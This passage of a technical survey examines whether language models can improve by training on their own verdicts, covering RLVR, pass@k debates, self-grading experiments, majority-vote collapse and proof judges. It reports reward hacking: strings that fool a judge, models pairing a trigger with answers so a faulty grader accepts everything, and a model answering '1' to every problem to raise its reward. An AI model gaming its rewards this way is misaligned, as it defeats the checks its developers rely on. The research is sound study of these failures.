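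Retraining the judge helps for a while. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge, then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of wrong answers it accepted during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judge happened again. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

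Most of this evidence is narrow. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during actual reinforcement learning, and each study covered one task or a few models.

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct grader on every tenth step was enough to restore most of the progress where accuracy had levelled off, but where training had collapsed, they needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers, so the faulty grader still accepted everything and only the correct one provided useful feedback.

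## Does training on checked answers create new ability?

The third premise of the case for self-grading is that training enables a model to solve new problems, not just to solve old ones more consistently. A sound grader doesn't guarantee this, because it can only select from answers the model already produces.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, so its pass@1 is 0.1%. With 1,024 attempts it would find a right answer about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64. Reinforcement learning then raises its pass@1 to 50%. This looks like a new ability to anyone who asks the model only once, but like an old ability made easier to use to someone who could run 1,024 attempts and recognise the right answer among them.

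A language model gives every token some probability, so its success rate before training is never exactly zero, and a later success can't prove that the ability is new. Even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. The dispute is therefore about what a model can solve in a feasible number of attempts. The number of feasible attempts also limits training. With groups of 16 answers, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts yields a right answer in about one group in 63. If the model solves it once in a million attempts, a right answer takes about 62,500 groups.

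### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained by RLVR with their *base models*, the versions before that training, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

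On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's answers high probabilities, as it would its own typical answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR makes right answers easier to find without adding new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

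Better access to abilities the base model already has can still help a lot. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and each left the model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So there was plenty of room for improvement even if the base model sets a ceiling. But such a ceiling would stop the gains from compounding. They left open whether much longer training could exceed it.

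### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory of what a model can gain by rewarding its own preferred answers. They call this *sharpening*. The simplest version rewards an answer *y* to a prompt *x* by its probability under the base model:

*r*(*y* | *x*) = log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Sharpening can help because a model's usual way of writing doesn't always find its most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. B has only one, so its answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing the more likely token at each step leads to one of the 20% answers and misses the 40% one. The model can easily calculate the probability of any answer, but finding the most likely one can require an enormous search.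 Sharpening does this search during training so that the model doesn't have to repeat it later.

With a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the base model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is a model whose answers have probabilities proportional to

*π*(*y* | *x*)^(1 + 1/*β*)

When *β* is 1, this squares the original probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The 40% answer rises to 57%, and the others fall from 20% to 14% each. As *β* shrinks, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%. If that answer is wrong, accuracy approaches zero. The theory guarantees that the model will give its most likely answer, but whether that answer is right depends on what the model had already learned.

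Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step.

They also proved a limit. Let *y*\* be the likeliest answer to a prompt, and define the *coverage coefficient* as

*C* = E[1 / *π*(*y*\* | *x*)]

averaged over prompts. If the likeliest answer always has a probability of one in 1,000, *C* is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to *C*. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes manage with fewer, if what it learns from one answer tells it enough about others.

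Training with a checker rewards correct answers rather than the likeliest ones, so it can reinforce a solution that the model rarely gives. The proofs about self-reward therefore don't show that RLVR is limited to sharpening. But RLVR also needs coverage, because the model has to produce a correct answer before the checker can reward it.

Researchers have also looked for signs of sharpening in a model's parameters. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a number puzzle. Every ten steps, they discarded all but the largest component of the change to each table of parameters. The models earned less reward in training but did almost as well on the test. Ye and colleagues take this to support the view that RLVR mainly makes sampling more efficient. But a mathematically simple change can have large effects,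 so the result is weak evidence about whether an ability is new.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@*k* overstates the ability of base models, because a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

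Checking the final answer can also improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, so 41% of the answers are right. Under the group formula, attempts with sound reasoning have an average advantage of about +1.00, and those with flawed reasoning have one of about −0.43. The answer check works as a noisy grader of the reasoning, with a *J* of 0.7, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

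The evidence for the stricter measure depends on the judge, and a small human check was less favourable to the trained model. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that their models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain much of the base model's coverage there, and they are unlikely to explain its lead in programming, where a solution must pass a whole set of tests.

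Higher accuracy doesn't always come from better reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of task. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. After training, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the tasks. Its influence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where the reasoning had little influence and another model couldn't follow it, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. A small amount of training on good worked examples beforehand largely fixed the problem.

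### Gains from meaningless rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that training with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so almost three-quarters of the apparent benefit of checking answers came without any checking. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME.

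Memorisation probably accounts for part of this. The Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

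Another proposed cause of the gains is the cap on each training update, which may strengthen habits the model already has, such as solving mathematics problems by writing code. Researchers still disagree about this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites one group that attributes the gains to the cap and another that found no consistent improvement.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later reported a large gain outside the Qwen family, from training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. The model's accuracy on real mathematics problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt still told it to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence of new ability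 unless researchers also test random rewards and use problems that the model can't have seen.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher by learning to finish its answers within the token limit developers set, because an unfinished answer scores zero. If a model finishes half its answers and gets 80% of those right, it scores 40%. If training makes it finish three-quarters of them with the same accuracy, it scores 60%, although it reasons no better.

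Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, used this idea to divide each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

*Finishing* is the part of the gain that comes from answering within the limit, and *reliability* is the part that comes from being right more often once finished. *Reach* covers problems that the trained model solved but the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, having finished each one. Eight attempts can miss a solution by chance, so Yang subtracted the same quantity with the two models swapped.

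The study compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. All the base models could already reason at length, which Yue and colleagues had not tested in detail. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. When Yang instead used each model's own training limit, the average gains on 300 physics problems were as follows:

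| Trained models | Finishing (points) | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 whose base models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| The 16 whose base models nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Average reach was only 0.3 points, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Giving the base models more tokens often had the same effect as training them. On the problems where training helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the base models scored 44% at that limit and the trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

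Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Only five turned out to be real differences in physics. In most of the others, the base model solved the problem when given more attempts, the difference disappeared in new samples, or the two models had written the same answer in different forms. Gains in reliability also relied on steps the base model already used. A language model could identify the step that made the trained model's solution work in 26 cases, and in all 26 it found the same step somewhere in the base model's attempts.

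The definition of reach is strict, however. Yang didn't count a trained model's success on a problem as reach if the base model failed all eight attempts but ran out of tokens in at least one. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain for models in the larger group and a third for those in the smaller one. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of these problems. Counting them all would raise reach above two points for only one model, ProRL v2, whose reach would be 6.7 points.

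Yang also chose the 300 physics problems from those that another model could sometimes solve, which left less room for reach. A harder, unfiltered set of 671 physics problems gave similar results. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters showed more reach than any smaller model, but some of this came from strict answer matching, so it is still unclear whether reach grows with scale.

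### Longer, staged and guided training

If rare successes take many updates to spread, short training runs may miss them. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that base models can't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA, where the method was developed, later found that more training steps eventually stopped helping and turned to sampling more answers per problem. Yang's results for ProRL v2 are mixed. Its entire gain on the physics problems came from finishing more answers, but it also accounted for two of the five real physics wins. Across the models in that study, longer training didn't predict greater reach.

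An experiment with artificial problems gives clearer evidence of new ability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. The researchers rewarded the model only for reaching the right final letter, and limited answers to 256 tokens so that the usual method would be too long for harder problems.

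Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved problems at that level within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. Training on successful answers alone, as in STaR, worked faster at first but levelled off. It taught the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones, whereas reinforcement learning also made steps common in failed answers less likely.

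The shortcuts never became common when the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive shortening steps, even if the total number of such steps was the same. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds the procedure from components the base model already has. They found a similar pattern when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits. On seven of nine test circuits, the model correctly applied one shortcut that it had never seen demonstrated or needed in training.

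Some of this would count as finishing by Yang's measure, because the base model already had a longer route that didn't fit within the limit. But the combined steps were new, so a low score for reach doesn't prove that a model has learned no new methods. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports another strong result on artificial problems, in which a model with a 0% success rate at 128 attempts on a family of programming puzzles solved the entire family after reinforcement learning in stages.

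On ordinary mathematics, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help a model start learning from problems it couldn't yet solve. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the limits of the model's ability. Next, they fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

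Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In total, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed, but they failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

This supports the idea that the ceiling can move, but it doesn't show that checking alone can move it, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge. Some of the gain may also come from models finishing more of their answers. One of the five base models had already learned to reason at length, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt. The reasoning models that Yang tested got 85–91% of their finished answers right on the same benchmark. A tight token limit, which cuts off long answers, could explain much of that difference.

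### The mathematics results of 2026

Frontier models have solved problems that no person had solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

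Memorised benchmark answers can't explain results like these, because there was no existing proof to memorise. The results also show that AI systems can go beyond the mathematics humans have already worked out. But they don't show how much of this ability came from training on checked answers, since larger models, better pretraining data, longer reasoning and search at the time of use could all have contributed.

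Training on checked answers very probably played some part in the performance of OpenAI's unreleased model. OpenAI has credited reinforcement learning for its reasoning models since o1, and open models such as DeepSeek's have improved a lot through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). But outsiders can't sample the base version of the unreleased model, so they can't compare it with the trained version, as Yue and colleagues did with open models.

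Studies of small models can't fill this gap, partly because they test short problems. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is under 3%. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice it could almost never complete the proof. Greater reliability on short problems can therefore give a model new ability on long ones.

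The amount of training also differs. One programming model that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, while Xiaomi used more than 25,000 answers in each step. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale training and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

A more direct test would be to give the base version of OpenAI's model the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computation, and use Lean to identify any correct formal proofs. If the base model proved nearly as many theorems, the later training would mainly have improved efficiency. If it proved very few, that training would have created new ability in the sense required for the third premise.

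## Can a model's own verdicts replace ground truth?

Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers graded most of the training described so far. The strong case for self-grading does without them, so it holds only if training a model on its own verdicts in a closed loop works about as well as training on ground truth. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, Google, June 2026) compared the two directly.

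### Knights and knaves

The study used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight, and his true statement would make Ann a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so a program can grade answers without error. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, up to 256 for eight people.

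In the basic experiment, the researchers trained a model on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. The model wrote eight solutions to each training puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and wrong if at most 40% were, and discarded the rest. They then paired solutions labelled right with solutions labelled wrong, and trained the model to make the right one in each pair more probable relative to the wrong one. In the comparison runs, they labelled solutions using the known answer instead.

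The main results are for Gemma 3, an open Google model, in the version with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Own verdicts | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round on a mixture with 2–5 people | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Two stages, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

In each row, the model's own verdicts produced about three-fifths of the gain that ground truth did. When the training schedule is the same, the gap between the two is 6 to 9 points. Qi and colleagues describe a gap of 8 to 13 points, but the 13 comes from comparing one round of self-grading with two stages of ground truth.

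The order of the two kinds of grading mattered. A model that used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and ground truth on the harder ones also reached 53.3%, so self-grading in the easy stage did not lower its final score. When the two were swapped, the model reached 48.0% at best, barely more than the 46.6% it had after the first stage. This favours the moderate version of the argument, because a self-improving model would need reliable verdicts mainly on problems near its limit.

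Repeating the closed loop on the same easy puzzles soon stopped helping much. Three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points to pass@1, raising it from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 only rose from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model was therefore getting better at puzzles it could already sometimes solve, as the theory of sharpening predicts. Its pass@1 also stayed well below the score a perfect judge could have reached by selecting from its answers.

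The best result for the strong version came from the model with 12 billion parameters. It started at 47.5% and reached 51.1% with simple self-checking. The researchers then let it criticise and revise its solutions over several turns, and trained it on pairs in which it had rejected one attempt and accepted the next. That raised accuracy to 52.8%, against 53.6% with ground truth, a difference small enough to be noise. However, the ground-truth run was a single round without revision. The smaller model gained almost 7 more points from a second stage of training with ground truth, so 53.6% may be well below what the 12-billion-parameter model could reach that way.

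Revision needs a capable model. When the 4-billion-parameter model revised 100 solutions once, it corrected 27 wrong ones but spoiled 12 right ones. The 1-billion-parameter version spoiled about as many as it corrected, and its accuracy stayed at 7.8%. But size isn't the only factor. Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, improved only from 17.3% to 19.4% with either closed-loop method, but reached 30.6% with ground truth.

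The judges' mistakes explain part of the pattern. Qi and colleagues gave each model 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to judge. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so *J*, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was 0.10. The smallest model's *J* was 0.02, close to chance. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, raising its *J* to 0.44. This supports the strong version, whose second premise requires the judge to keep up with the generator. It also contrasts with the experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, in which learning to solve problems barely improved a small model's judgement.

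A prompt may also keep a model from judging as well as it can. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma judged 68% of solutions correctly with a prompt written specially for these puzzles, and 90% with a general prompt that told it to check each step against the conditions.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary reasoning tasks. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model using its own verdicts on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and science questions that a program cannot check. The model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems that use tables, but slipped from 89.2% to 89.0% on school mathematics. Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs added little, and scores fell on two of the five tests.

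These results fit the view of critics who expect closed loops to stop producing improvement, but they are harder to interpret than the puzzle results. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from plausible ones. Without ground truth for the training questions, they couldn't determine whether the cause was that or a mismatch between those questions and the tests. There is also no run trained on ground truth to show how much improvement was possible.

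### When a model votes on its own answers

A model can produce verdicts more simply by majority vote. Zuo and colleagues used this method, rewarding answers that matched the most common one.

Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time with 5 answers, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. The vote is more accurate than a single answer, so the model can learn from it. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32%, 15% and 2% of the time, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that the model generally can't detect this without outside help, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

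Training then entrenches the mistake. Take a group of 16 answers in which 7 give the same wrong answer, 5 are correct and the other 4 are all different. The wrong answer wins the vote, and the group formula penalises the correct answers exactly as much as the four stray ones. As the wrong answer spreads, the advantages change as follows:

| Answers that give the popular wrong answer | Advantage of the wrong answer | Advantage of a correct answer |
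|---|---|---|
| 7 of 16 | +1.13 | −0.88 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

With ground truth, the one correct answer in the last row would have an advantage of +3.87. The vote flips the sign of every advantage in that row, so training discourages the correct answer and reinforces the wrong one. *JURY-RL* (2026) derives the general result that, as agreement approaches 100%, the advantage for agreeing shrinks to zero and the penalty for dissent grows without limit. Once all 16 answers agree on a wrong answer, the group has no effect on training and the error goes uncorrected.

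Weak majorities cause a different problem. If 3 answers agree and the other 13 all differ, each of the three gets an advantage of +2.08, more than the winners get in any row of the table. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. That would protect a model from chance agreement, but not from a mistake it makes consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that false majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

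Even so, voting can work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the majority vote among its own 32 answers to each problem. They tested it on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. They tried three training sets, and with two of them the model matched one trained on the official answers.

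The third training set, DAPO, was harder and larger, with 17,398 problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with official answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with official answers, and then collapsed. Just then, the model's reward from its own votes jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. The reward doesn't discourage this, because identical answers always agree with each other.

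*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned to answer "1" to every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they took all the votes from the original model before training and never updated them. Training stayed stable, and the results were about as good as with fresh votes. But this gives up the recursive part of the method, because improvements in the model no longer improve the verdicts it trains on. Second, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how strongly the votes agreed. This delayed the collapse long enough for the model to match one trained with official answers on the full set. Third, they stopped training when performance peaked,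 which they could detect using official answers to 1% of the problems.

The model didn't collapse when it trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. It settled on one answer to each problem, and once all its answers agreed, training had no further effect. A loop that needs a constant supply of new problems isn't protected from collapse in this way.

### Judges that learn their job

A judge can also assess an answer on its merits instead of counting how often it appears. In 2024, self-rewarding language models applied this idea in a closed loop, where the same model wrote and scored responses, so each round of training changed both the writer and the judge. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu call this the first widely noted case of a truly recursive training loop. They attribute its typical failure to the writer and judge sharing parameters, since a model tends to approve the mistakes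 it is inclined to make. In one analysis they cite, rewards tied to a model's confidence were too high for the wrong answers it was most sure of.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained the judge first, with human help. Their aim was to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check and for which there is no final answer to compare. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The judge then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with the reward

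*R* = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A judge can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults that supposedly justify it. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the judge's reports, and DeepSeek used their grades to train another judge, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and warrant the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the proof judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the proof judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of accuracy in its scores, although the meta-verifier itself gave these ratings.

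DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs, using the judge's score as the main reward. The model often rated its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made it submit an assessment with each proof, and gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the assessment 0.24. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

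As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new examples. At first people labelled them, with the judge's reports to help. DeepSeek later automated the work in three steps:

1. The judge examines each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier votes on every report that claims to have found a fault.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. Anything in between is thrown out or sent to an expert.

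In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and its verdicts agreed well with those of experts in spot checks. It relies on a judge being more likely to find a real fault if it checks many times rather than once, and on faults being easier to confirm than to find.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them until one passed all 64 of its own checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the judge.

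This is the best evidence that a model can grade work that no program can check, even as the work gets harder. The loop isn't closed, however, because people wrote the marking scheme, scored the first proofs, graded the first reports and helped with the labels in the early rounds. The last two rounds show that human labeling can stop at some point, but two rounds are too few to show that the judge would stay accurate indefinitely.

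At NVIDIA, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on the method in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They trained versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, largely with DeepSeek's reward, but left out its self-assessment part. Their system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from two versions of the model were favourable. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the threshold for gold. This loop wasn't closed either, because DeepSeek's models wrote the proofs for one stage of training and helped choose the problems for another.

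The official marks also exposed a weakness in the model judges. The system's own verdicts implied a score of about 32, and so did the grades from a separate panel of models that marked the proofs afterwards. The whole difference from the official score came from two problems on which the models gave credit that the official graders withheld. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. Adding more model judges wouldn't remove it if they all overlook the same thing.

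Other recent judges still rely on outside information about what is correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof judge with rewards based on agreement with experts, and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate examinations. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, need no expert verdicts. They show one copy of a model the reference solution to a problem, which makes it a better judge, and train another copy to reach the same judgement without seeing the solution. Training the generator with this judge produced gains that remained after the judge was removed. The model learns from a copy of itself, but the information that improves its judgement comes from the reference solutions.

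### Model collapse

Self-generated data can also damage a model when no reward is involved. As Zenil and colleagues showed, models that only imitate their predecessors lose rare outputs, which can lead to *model collapse*. Suppose that 1% of a model's proofs use an unusual but valid method. A random sample of 100 proofs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A successor that reproduced the frequencies in such a sample would never use the method, and later generations could not recover it from that successor's output.

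Filtering a model's output can prevent collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that even imperfect graders prevented it in two tasks, calculating a property of matrices and summarising news. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a linear regression model that estimates unknown numbers from noisy data, generates new data from its estimates, and is retrained on only the data that an outside grader finds plausible. Over many rounds, the model's estimates converge on the grader's, whether or not those are correct.

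For example, suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 14, and the grader's estimate is 11. The model's error will shrink from 4 to 1 and stay there. A model that started at 10.5 would also end at 11, doubling its error to 1. A stricter grader changes only how fast the estimate reaches 11. Yi and colleagues found that filtering helped a small image generator that started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered pictures, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. Without the filter, they became badly distorted.

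In that experiment, an outside grader supplied the missing information. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies training without such a grader. It first proves that errors grow exponentially when models train recursively without enough real data. It then proves that, under certain conditions, filtering a model's output by the model's own confidence is enough to prevent collapse, even if all the training data is synthetic.

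The theorem supports the strong version less than its title might suggest. It guarantees stability, and a model can remain stable without learning anything new, so it doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. A confidence filter can also help only where confidence correlates with quality. The model that learned to answer "1" was almost always wrong despite being completely consistent. A confidently mistaken model is like Yi and colleagues' biased grader, and filtering by its confidence will preserve its mistakes.

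### How little outside signal is enough

Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that pure closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. They think the open question is how little outside signal is enough, and nobody has established the "exchange rate" between that signal and self-generated data.

Several experiments suggest that a small amount of ground truth can help a lot. The survey describes one called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round increased the amount of new information again. Shafayat and colleagues needed official answers to about 174 problems to know when to stop training on 17,398. In the puzzle experiment, using ground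 truth only in the second of two stages worked as well as using it in both.

But these amounts aren't comparable. Mirror Loop didn't train its models, and the researchers used the 174 answers to decide when to stop, not to teach the model. The amount needed also varies with the grader's mistakes, as Egashira and colleagues found when they replaced a faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals.

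The strong version requires that models need no ground truth, or that the amount they need falls to zero as they improve. Gemma's results hint that the amount falls with size, since self-grading came closer to matching a single round of ground truth at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion. Qwen's poor result at 7 billion shows that size isn't the only factor. To measure how much ground truth self-grading can replace, researchers would have to train the same models with ground truth for 0%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the problems, over enough rounds to reveal a slow collapse, and then repeat the experiment with larger models.

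## Can a model set its own problems?

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as a model improves, because it learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Training therefore needs a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and these have to get harder as it improves.

The fourth premise of the case for self-grading is that the model can write such problems itself, as people can. In this kind of self-play, the model is the *proposer* when it invents problems and the *solver* when it answers them. AlphaZero's opponent was always the right strength, but a proposer can easily write problems that are trivial, impossible or meaningless. Something also still has to determine the right answers.

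### Python as the referee

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write and solve problems about short Python programs. Running a program shows what it outputs, so nobody has to supply an answer key. The training loop has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different program, together with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The software discards it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs when run twice. Otherwise the output completes the problem.
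3. The solver sees part of the problem and fills in the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a description and half of a set of examples. Python checks the answer.
4. Training updates the model in both roles. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer's reward depends on the share *s* of the solver's attempts that succeed.

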